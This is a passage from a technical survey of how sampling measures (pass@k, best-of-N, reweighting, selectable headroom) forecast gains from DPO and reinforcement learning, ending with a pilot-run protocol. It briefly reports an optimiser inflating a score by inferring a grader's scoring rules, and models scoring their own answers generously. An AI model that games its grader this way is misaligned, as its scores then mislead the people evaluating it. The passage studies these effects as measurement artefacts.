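Putting the observed rate of 0.125 into $1-(1-p)^8$ gives only 0.66. The formula is concave in $p$, so even when errors in $p$ average to zero, they make the result too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that this shortfall did not fully disappear even with more than $5k$ samples, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reproduced the bias in simulations.

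*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires answers drawn independently from the model and an $n$ that is reasonably large relative to $k$. An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. When 2 of 16 samples are correct, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.02 to 0.38, which puts pass@8 between 0.12 and 0.98. The estimate from one prompt is therefore almost uninformative, but the errors largely cancel in an average over several hundred prompts.

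Here are four invented prompts with 16 samples each:

| Prompt | Correct | pass@1 | pass@8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.125 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| C | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| D | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

On average, a sampled answer is right 41% of the time, and the best of eight is right 69% of the time. All of the difference comes from B and C, the boundary prompts, where the model succeeds in some samples and fails in others.

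The estimator is undefined when $k$ is larger than $n$, so pass@k must then be extrapolated. The common method fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes, which fails when the true curve has a different slope at large $k$. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead fit a beta distribution to the success rates of all the prompts and compute pass@k from it. Their estimates were much closer to the results of drawing 10,000 real samples per problem. They also advise drawing more samples for hard prompts. In an idealised version of the problem, the best number of samples for a prompt with success rate $p$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$, which peaks at $p = 1/(2k)$, or about 6% for pass@8.

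### Best-of-N as a reference point

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. With a perfect right-or-wrong grader, its success rate is pass@N, so its gain over an average answer is $1-(1-p)^N-p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the success rate at which this gain is largest:

$$p = 1 - N^{-1/(N-1)}$$

For $N = 8$, the peak is at a starting success rate of about 0.26, which best-of-8 raises to 0.91. The peak is at 0.5 for $N = 2$ and 0.06 for $N = 64$.

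Estimating headroom on open-ended prompts requires win rates against a fixed opponent, such as the reference answers in AlpacaEval 2, for both the model's average answer and its best of $N$. The best answer's win rate against one more random answer from the same model doesn't measure headroom. If a consistent judge never gives two answers the same score, each of the $N+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the best of $N$ wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. For best-of-8 that is 89%, however much or little the answers differ in quality.

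### A ceiling from the KL-regularised optimum

Best-of-N requires $N$ samples for every answer, whereas a trained model has to do well in one attempt while staying close to the reference model. The formula derived in the first section describes the best possible compromise: multiply each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale. The samples already occur with the starting model's probabilities, so a trainer can estimate the mean reward at the optimum by reweighting them:

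$$\hat r_\beta = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}}$$

Suppose four answers have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and beta is 1. The weights are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, and the weighted mean is 1.46. The plain mean is 1, so the estimated gain is 0.46.

A simpler expression shows what drives this gain. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$ and $\mu(\lambda)$ for the mean reward after reweighting, $\mathbb{E}[r e^{\lambda r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$. Differentiating the quotient gives

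$$\mu'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r^2] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

where the subscript marks averages over the reweighted answers. At $\lambda=0$ the weights are all equal, so to first order the gain is the variance of the starting model's rewards divided by beta. In the example the variance is 0.5, close to the exact gain of 0.46. A prompt whose answers all score the same offers no gain at any beta. (Preference variance applies a similar idea to preference probabilities.)

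Right-or-wrong rewards give an exact formula, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out in detail. Let $w=\exp(1/\beta)$ be the factor by which reweighting multiplies correct answers. The success rate at the optimum is

$$p' = \frac{pw}{1-p+pw}$$

With beta at 0.5, $w$ is 7.39:

| $p$ before | $p$ at the optimum | Gain | First-order gain | Gain from best-of-8 |
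|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.095 | 0.29 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.05 |

These figures are calculated, not measured on trained models. The first-order gain, $p(1-p)/\beta$, is symmetric around one half, but the exact gain is largest at $p = 1/(1+\sqrt w)$, which is 0.27 here. The exact gain is asymmetric because the variance changes as the success rate climbs, increasing for a prompt that starts at 0.05 and decreasing for one that starts at 0.95.

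On the four invented prompts, the same factor would raise the mean success rate from 0.41 to 0.60, compared with 0.69 for best-of-8. For right-or-wrong grades, best-of-N is also a reweighting of this kind, because it makes correct answers more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another, but its strength varies with the prompt. Best-of-8 is equivalent to a beta of about 0.48 on a prompt that the model almost never solves and 0.18 on one that it solves half the time.

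Beta is hard to interpret by itself for a similar reason. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% success rate takes a beta of 0.23 from a starting rate of 10%, but 0.45 from a starting rate of 50%. He suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating beta from the measured $p$. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty, the success rate converges to a fixed point above the starting rate. This fixed point again depends on the starting rate and the strength of the penalty.

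The distance from the reference model also limits the gain. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that the improvement in true reward can't grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1 the bound is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a policy that has moved only 0.02 nats from the reference model can't have gained more than 0.10. A common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.20 nats for $N=8$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this is only an upper bound. In one of its examples, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, however many answers are sampled.

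### Where the ceiling misleads

The choice of $w$ determines the result, and theory does not supply a realistic value. At a beta of 0.1, $w$ is 22,026, so a single correct answer among 16 gives an estimated ceiling of 0.999, and the estimate shows only whether the model ever succeeded. Prompts with a success rate of 0.7% would gain the most, but that rate is far too low for 16 samples to measure. Real DPO runs also stop well short of their optimum, as the ranking accuracies in the previous section showed. It is more useful to estimate $w$ from an earlier run. If prompts that started at 0.50 ended at 0.60, their odds rose by a factor of 1.5. With that factor, a prompt at 0.05 would reach only 0.07, and prompts at 0.45 would gain the most.

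Small samples and heavy-tailed rewards cause related errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that averages of exponentiated rewards become more sensitive to rare, high-reward answers as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose one answer in a thousand scores 10, the rest score 0 and beta is 1. The optimal policy gives that rare answer 96% of the probability, for a mean reward of 9.6. A set of 16 samples misses it 98% of the time, and the estimated ceiling is then 0. If the reward model gave the 10 by mistake, even the true ceiling of 9.6 would be an artefact of that mistake. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$, is a quick check. A value near 1 means a single sample determines the estimate.

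The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer independently. Dymetman illustrates the problem with a tiny model that writes strings of three symbols, graded correct if the first and last match. The trained model cannot use the first symbol to choose the last, so it can reach a success rate near 1 only by repeating itself. At a beta of 0.05, it gave a single string 99.3% of the probability, although nine strings were correct. The estimated success rate can therefore be right while the variety of answers collapses. He and colleagues found something similar in theorem-proving experiments, where standard GRPO clearly improved the success rate for up to 16 attempts but did worse than the starting model with several hundred.

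Finally, the calculation leaves out transfer between prompts, which sampling doesn't measure. Training that improves responses to one prompt may improve or worsen responses to others.

### Three causes of a flat result

Sometimes the best sampled answer to a prompt scores no higher than the average one. This has three common explanations, and what to do next depends on which one applies.

**If the model always succeeds**, the prompts are too easy and harder ones are needed. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested automatic prompt optimisation on a reasoning model that already solved all 60 problems from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, so no optimiser could improve its score.

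**The model never succeeds.** This is harder to establish, because a prompt with a true success rate of 5% yields no correct answer in 16 samples 44% of the time. If further sampling still yields no correct answers, the reason for the failures matters. Yang and Li distinguish missing knowledge, truncated output and formatting errors. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15 and all six of their optimisation methods ended at the bottom of the scale. A longer limit would help there, but a better prompt would not. On expert-level questions with no such limit, the methods again tied, with two or three correct answers out of 30, because the model lacked the knowledge. Formatting errors are the easiest to fix. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two models improved more than predicted after one round of training, simply because they had learned to put the answer in the place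 the grader checked.

Yang and Li's conclusions about knowledge are about prompts, and training can teach a model facts that no prompt can supply. But pairs built only from the model's own wrong answers don't contain the missing facts, so they need a correct answer from another source.

**The grader gives the same grade to answers that differ in quality.** When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. A simple test is to add an answer with a known error to each set and see whether it gets a lower grade than the others.

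A grader's scores can also rise without real improvement. In one case, Yang and Li found that prompt optimisation raised a score by 0.14, and they traced about 0.035 of this to the optimiser working out the scoring rules from the grader's feedback.

### Selectable headroom

Pass@k relies on having some way to recognise the correct answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that this exists for code with good tests, formal proofs and questions with an answer key, but not for most uses of a language model. Building preference pairs involves the same difficulty, since the grader decides which answer to mark as better. Selectable headroom is the part of the headroom that the available grader can find by picking among the model's own samples.

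Song and colleagues formalised it as the generation-verification gap. Let $u_i$ be the true quality of answer $i$ and $\hat u_i$ the grader's score. The gap for a prompt is

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i\,w(\hat u_i)}{\sum_i w(\hat u_i)} - \frac1N\sum_i u_i$$

where $w$ turns a score into a weight. With $w(\hat u)=\exp(\hat u/\beta)$ this is the reweighting from the previous section, except that the grader's scores set the weights while the true quality measures the result. It can therefore be negative. Measuring it requires true grades for a sample of answers, even if training will use only the cheaper grader.

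An imperfect grader can greatly reduce headroom. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct, and the grader accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Correct answers then make up $0.20/(0.20+0.30) = 40\%$ of those accepted. This is a gain of 15 percentage points over the original 25%, compared with 75 points for a perfect grader. If the grader accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the gain would be zero.

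The measurements of Song and colleagues cover models from 2023 and 2024, each grading its own answers. They vary greatly by task:

- On trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41% of the time, but selecting by its own grades added less than one point. A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.
- On small sudoku puzzles, the same model was right 9% of the time, and selection added 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing.
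- On school mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every grading method, even though some of their answers were correct.

The gap grew with a more capable grader and shrank with a more capable writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The gap also can't be large when the success rate is already high, so Song and colleagues define a relative gap, which divides each prompt's gap by the distance to a perfect score. They list three conditions for improvement: the answers must vary, the grader must be informative, and the training must reproduce the reweighted distribution faithfully. When models trained repeatedly on their own selections, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

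In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues measured how much of the headroom a stronger selector could recover on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0% of the bugs, and a perfect choice among eight attempts would have fixed 79.0%. Their selector, which rejects weak candidates and compares the rest in pairs, reached 76.4%, or 78% of the possible gain.

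A second experiment isolated the effect of the selector by using a fixed set of attempts from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, so pass@k stayed the same. Giving the selector more information about the software raised its share of the possible gain from 24% to 40%, and its advantage over guessing in a single comparison from 4 to 9 percentage points. Repeated votes can amplify a small advantage, but only if they are independent. According to the bound in the paper, reducing the error on one pair to 5% would take about 940 votes with a 4-point advantage and about 185 with a 9-point advantage. Repeated judgements by one model often share the same mistakes, so voting may help much less.

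### Sharpening: the model as its own grader

A model's own probabilities are the cheapest grader of all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call training towards the answers in which a model is most confident sharpening. In its simplest form, the reward is the answer's log-probability under the starting model. Putting $r=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ into the reweighting formula gives

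$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At a beta of 1, this squares every probability and then rescales, so answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Sharpening adds no information, so it helps only if the model's most likely answers tend to be its best ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that they often are, and that the obstacle is computational, because finding the most probable answer can be intractable even though a model can easily calculate the probability of a given one.

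They analyse two ways of training a sharpened model. One fine-tunes on best-of-N selections and works if the starting model gives its most likely answer enough probability for sampling to find it. The other uses reinforcement learning and can avoid this requirement by exploring during training. In a test without training, they drew 50 answers per question and kept the most probable. This raised accuracy in 24 of 42 combinations of model and task, compared with greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 26% for Mistral 7B on competition mathematics but fell by 12% for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. The same model can have selectable headroom on one task and none on another, even with the same grader.

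### When an oracle gains and a learned selector loses

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, found a sharper contrast in robotics. Their robot policies sample possible actions and predict what the scene will look like after each one. Gao and colleagues use "selectable headroom" slightly differently, to mean how much better the best candidate is once the effect of luck is removed.

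Luck explained most of the apparent headroom. The standard method tries each candidate action once, lets the robot continue and keeps the best outcome. With 16 candidates on three kitchen tasks, this gave an estimated gain of 10.2 points. When Gao and colleagues chose the candidate using three runs and scored it on a new one, the gain was 0.9 points. Noisy grading inflates estimates for text in the same way. If a judge grades eight equally good answers with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the highest grade will be about 1.4 points above the average. Grading each answer twice, then selecting by one grade and reporting the other, removes this bias.

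The paper's benchmark, HeadroomBench, also includes candidates that deliberately shift the planned movement by several centimetres. These do create headroom. On the test set, an oracle with access to the outcomes of other runs beat the default action by 11 points. Selecting by the model's own value estimate, a learned prediction of success, scored 8 to 10 points below the default, as did choosing at random. Most of the shifts made the action worse, so selecting without useful information lowered performance.

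The value estimate predicted well which situations would end in success, but its ranking of the candidates within a single situation was almost unrelated to their outcomes. A reward model for text could fail in the same way, separating easy prompts from hard ones but failing to rank two answers to the same prompt. Only its accuracy within prompts matters for building preference pairs. Gao and colleagues then trained a selector on the outcomes of competing actions and let it intervene only when it predicted failure. The robot's success rate rose from 76.9% to 81.6%.

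## How well measurements before training predict the gain

The only way to test a headroom estimate is to train the model and compare the actual gain with the estimate. Most published tests concern reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, usually with GRPO, and one concerns supervised fine-tuning. The DPO studies discussed below report results after training but include no forecasts made beforehand, so the reinforcement learning results apply to DPO only by analogy. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model samples itself, while a preference pair can contain an answer from a stronger model.

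### When a high fine-tuning score misleads

Developers often choose the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best benchmark scores for the next stage of training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that checkpoint is also the best after GRPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, varying the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the kind of solution. They then trained every version with GRPO and measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

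The model that scored best after fine-tuning often did not score best after reinforcement learning. Mistral's fine-tuning score rose for up to four passes over the same data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, but after reinforcement learning those models scored well below models trained on a random sample. Extra passes lowered Qwen3 4B's final score, even though fine-tuning had clearly improved its score before reinforcement learning.

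Two other measurements gave better forecasts. One was the loss on held-out worked solutions, which climbed as a model overfitted, even while its accuracy was still improving. The other was pass@64, estimated from 256 answers per problem. Here are the rank correlations with the final score, where 1 means the same order:

| Choice to be made | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
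| How much data, how many passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| How much data, how many passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which solutions to train on | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which solutions to train on | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entry for held-out loss because it is not comparable between models trained on different kinds of solution. A model trained on short solutions will have a high loss on long ones, regardless of its ability.

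Predicting the final score is harder than predicting the order. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the other half. For Mistral and the choice of data quantity, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation, pass@64 explained 57% and held-out loss 79%, but the standard errors on the last two figures were around 30 percentage points. The final scores are also somewhat inflated, since each is the best of at least four training runs. The correlations leave out Qwen3, whose versions had final scores so similar that there was little variation to predict.

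### A better start is not a larger gain

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and some relation is unavoidable because later checkpoints are better at almost everything.

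The relation is also less dependable than it looks in their plot. With certain random seeds, training from some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve the model, and the reported results include only the runs that worked. The same checkpoint, with the same pass@k, could therefore have produced a large gain or none, depending on the seed.

Predicting the final score is also different from predicting the gain. Bansal and colleagues pre-trained two models on the same data, one four times as large as the other. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from the training than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training increased its gain substantially. To help decide whether to train at all, a predictor needs to track the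 final score minus the starting score, and few studies report whether it does.

### Trial fine-tunes

A developer can test how a model will respond to training by training it briefly, rather than inferring the response from samples. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes the pre-training of 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. During pre-training, the developers gave saved checkpoints the same short fine-tune on about 6 billion tokens, which revealed progress that did not show up on the ordinary benchmarks. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, the average base score stayed around 65, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. If the team had relied on the base scores alone, they might have stopped early or changed a recipe that was working.

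Checkpoints' scores before and after fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints but only 0.44 among 10 later ones, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few checkpoints. The base scores of those ten differed by just 1.2 points, so noise could easily reorder them. How long the same ten had trained had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their fine-tuned scores. Such a steady rise is hard to explain by chance, even though the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once.

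*No Second Run* also proposes a way to compare how quickly different models learn. It fits the score after $N$ units of fine-tuning data with a line on a logarithmic scale:

$$s(N) = b + k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here $b$ is the score at the first measured point, $N_0$, and $k$ is the gain from ten times as much data. The data needed to reach a target score $s^*$ is $N_0\cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$. For example, if model A starts at 50 and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, and model B starts at 40 and gains 10, then A needs 316 times $N_0$ to reach 60 and B needs 100 times $N_0$. The fit leaves out the untuned model because the jump in score from there to the first measured point often reflects learning the answer format. These trial runs used supervised fine-tuning, so a developer would have to check separately whether DPO gains follow the same curve.

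### Does training widen what a model can solve?

Pass@k at large $k$ would be a true ceiling if training could only make a model more reliable on problems it sometimes solves already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that current reinforcement learning does mostly that. In this debate, sharpening means that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large $k$ stays flat or falls, and expansion means that pass@k at large $k$ rises too. (Huang and colleagues used "sharpening" more narrowly, for training towards a model's most confident answers.)

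Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of $k$. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%. Pass@64 goes from 0.06 to 0.96, which looks like a new ability. With 10,000 samples, the model would almost certainly have solved the problem even before training, so pass@10,000 barely changes.

Several results favour sharpening:

- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and its pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those two figures are what 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30 would give, so the fall may amount to a single problem.
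- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 78% of them within eight on average.
- He and colleagues' theorem prover, described in the previous section, also did worse than its starting model when both had several hundred attempts.

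*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024 while training a trillion-parameter model, starting directly from pre-training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. If that pattern is general, a study that compares an already well-trained model with a slightly better-trained one will capture only this later, sharpening phase.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the gain depends on the starting point. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-trained checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned on worked solutions, fine-tuning produced most of the rise in pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen solutions to the same questions, which left little to discover. But they measured only up to 32 samples, and in the Qwen3 14B run the loss appeared only at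 64. They also gave the untrained checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained ones none, so the comparison may partly reflect prompting.

The outcome also depends on the training method. Under GRPO, a prompt on which every answer fails contributes nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model guidance from a teacher on a few problems near the edge of its ability, until some of its own answers succeeded and could be reinforced. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) changed the objective to reward the best answer in a group rather than the average one. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method beat both GRPO and an earlier method with the same aim. Its pass@256 was 5.2% higher than the earlier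 method's for one model and 2.4% higher for another.

By contrast, models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written-out reasoning stayed above their starting models even at large $k$, according to a blog summary of Yue and colleagues' paper (2026). DPO can resemble either this or training on the model's own answers, depending on whether its pairs are on-policy.

For planning, it is safest to treat pass@64 or so as a good guide to what an ordinary run on a fine-tuned model can achieve, but not as a hard limit. The evidence against a hard limit comes mainly from long runs, runs that start from a pre-trained model with no fine-tuning, and runs with outside help.

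### Training on the gap itself

If pass@k is turned into pass@1 by training, the most useful problems should be those that a model fails in one attempt but solves in several. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, tested this with a method called GapFT. For each training problem, they took the model's direct answer (its likeliest token at each step) and eight sampled ones, which sorts the problems into three groups:

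- $G$, where the direct answer is correct;
- $S$, where it is wrong but at least one sample is correct;
- $U$, where all nine answers are wrong.

GapFT fine-tunes on one correct sample from each problem in $S$. The main method it was compared with uses the same number of problems and training steps, but draws correct answers at random from $G$ and $S$. Both methods are supervised fine-tuning, so their results are not evidence about DPO or reinforcement learning. But each problem in $S$ also provides a preference pair, with the correct sample as the chosen answer and the wrong direct answer as the rejected one.

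The change in accuracy on new problems splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = p_S\,\kappa_S + p_U\,\kappa_U - p_G\,\rho_G$$

The $p$ terms are the shares of test problems in each group before training, $\kappa$ is the share of a group's failures that training corrects, and $\rho_G$ is the share of previously solved problems that the model fails after training. As an invented example, suppose 20% of problems are in $S$, 20% in $U$ and 60% in $G$. If training corrects half of $S$ and a tenth of $U$, but the model now fails 5% of $G$, the gain is $10+2-3 = 9$ percentage points.

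On two multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning, LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor, the gain followed the size of $S$:

| Model | Test problems in $S$ | Gain, LogiQA 2.0 | Gain, ReClor | Lead over random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 25% | 12.3 | 15.3 | 2.3 and 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Under 10% | 4.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 and 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | About 2% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.9 |

This is the most direct evidence that sampling can predict a gain and not only a final score, though it covers only three models. Qwen2.5 7B already solved nearly every problem that it could solve given eight samples, so it had little left to learn from its own answers. On competition mathematics, where it failed more of the problems that it could solve given eight samples, the same model gained 3.3 points. GapFT's lead over random selection averaged 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.5, but only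 one of the six comparisons had an interval that excluded zero.

In experiments on Llama, failures that the first sample corrected made up about a quarter of the training set but produced three to four fifths of the advantage over training on solved problems alone. Failures that needed five to eight samples added no measurable gain, because newly broken answers offset the extra corrections. When Liu and colleagues used the answer key to choose failures from both $S$ and $U$, accuracy was 9.5 points lower than with GapFT on LogiQA 2.0 and 6.9 points lower on ReClor. Most of the loss came from problems the model had previously solved, and adding solved problems to the training set eliminated it.

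The total gain can exceed the size of $S$. On LogiQA 2.0, nearly half of the corrections that GapFT added over training on solved problems were in $U$, so learning carried over to problems that sampling had failed to solve. Multiple-choice questions also make the groups harder to separate, because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time. When Liu and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the trained model's answers between problems, the number of corrections fell substantially, so the model had learned more than which option is correct most often.

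### What the DPO evidence adds

Kang and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether their predictors work for DPO. The existing results are few and mixed.

The most encouraging comes from Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters built by further training open Qwen models. They used two rounds of DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning and wanted to know whether it had kept its ability to produce good answers when sampled many times. Their tasks have graded rewards rather than right-or-wrong ones, so they measured reward@k, the expected best reward among $k$ answers. With $n$ rewards sorted from lowest to highest, $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$, the estimate is

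$$\text{reward@}k = \sum_{j=k}^{n} w_j\,r_{(j)}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers in which answer $j$ is the best. For rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, reward@1 is the mean, 0.50, and reward@2 is $(0.4 + 2\times 0.5 + 3\times 0.9)/6 = 0.68$. With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula reduces to the pass@k estimator.

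After DPO, reward@k was higher at every tested $k$ on all four groups of held-out tasks, so DPO improved single answers without reducing the best reward available from repeated sampling. It may have helped that stronger models wrote some of the chosen answers, and that the loss included a supervised term on the chosen answers, which works against likelihood displacement. The curves were measured after training with a single recipe, so they show how much headroom DPO left for the next stage but not whether the gain could have been predicted before training.

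At the other extreme, Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found almost no gain. They trained GPT-2 (2019, 124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning reached 89.87% accuracy, and adding DPO raised it to 90.05%. Both figures come from single runs scored on the same data used to pick the best checkpoint. The gain was small mostly because the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer the wrong one, so the pairs contained nothing that the labels had not already taught. Their loss formula also leaves out the reference model, which, with only two labels, makes it ordinary supervised training with the difference between the two scores multiplied by beta. The result is little evidence about DPO on open-ended answers, but it shows why a pilot should compare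 DPO with more fine-tuning as well as with the starting model.

A third result shows that models with similar benchmark scores before DPO can change by different amounts during it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pre-trained model with 1 billion parameters and made copies that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pre-training. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text about harmful requests, with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. After identical fine-tuning, the two scored within about a point of each other on instruction-following, refusal of harmful requests and general ability. After the same DPO training on UltraFeedback, the refusal score fell by 32.2 points for the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 for the other, averaged over three seeds.

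The difference persisted at a lower learning rate and also appeared under GRPO, where the two copies lost 16.9 and 6.1 points even though they learned the new task equally well. It shrank when the last 500 million tokens were a smaller share of pre-training, from 9.1 points after 49 billion earlier tokens to about 0.5 after 4 trillion. A fully trained model may therefore show little of it, unless its developers ended pre-training with a much larger block of special data. The study measured an unwanted side effect rather than the intended gain. Even so, two models with matching benchmark scores can respond differently to the same pairs, and a short DPO run can reveal differences that the benchmarks miss.

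### A pilot run

No tested formula predicts the gain from DPO, so the best available way to forecast it is a small trial with the actual pairs. The following protocol is based on the problems described above, and no study has validated it as a whole.

1. **Fix the outcome and the rule.** Choose one main measure, such as the win rate against the starting model, and the smallest gain that would justify the full run. List the abilities that must not decline, such as refusal of harmful requests, with a limit for each. Split the evaluation prompts in two, one half for choosing settings and the other for measuring the gain.
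2. **Draw a small subset of pairs at random.** Two thousand is a reasonable start. Hand-picked pairs would show what the best data can do, while a random subset shows what the full set is likely to do and gives later selection methods something to beat. Train with the same prompt format that the finished model will use. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, a DPO model trained without one of the system's standard prompts and then used with it saw its reward fall from 0.349 to 0.296.
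3. **Sweep the learning rate.** Try four or five values, each about three times the last, with beta fixed. A single learning rate cannot separate a lack of headroom from a bad setting. The best value for tasks can differ from the best one for chat, as Mahadik and colleagues found, so the choice should follow the main measure.
4. **Repeat the best setting with several seeds.** Each seed should draw a new random subset as well as a new training order. Also fine-tune on the chosen answers alone for the same number of steps, to see whether the comparisons add anything.
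5. **Apply the rule to the unused half of the prompts.**

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the mean gain. If the gains are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 points, the mean is 2.5, but the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 4.98. Five seeds with the same mean and spread would narrow it to between 1.3 and 3.7. However, more seeds can't make up for a small test set. If training changes the outcome on 20% of prompts, one run's measured gain has a standard error of about 2 points with 500 prompts and 1 point with 2,000.

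A pilot is better at detecting harm or a complete lack of response than at ranking candidates that all improve. Kang and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning the model with the fastest early progress may not finish highest, and DPO could behave the same way. Running the pilot at two sizes, say 1,000 and 4,000 pairs, shows whether the gain is still growing. The smaller run makes fewer updates, so its best learning rate may be too high for the full run.

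A workable stopping rule has three outcomes. The team goes ahead if the whole interval for the gain is above zero, the mean gain exceeds the smallest worthwhile gain, and no protected ability has fallen past its limit. It stops if the whole interval is below the smallest worthwhile gain at both sizes. Otherwise, it doubles the number of pairs once, uses fresh evaluation prompts and then decides, stopping if the result is still unclear. Without that last condition, the team can keep extending the pilot until chance produces a good result.

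## Choosing prompts and spending labels where the model is uncertain

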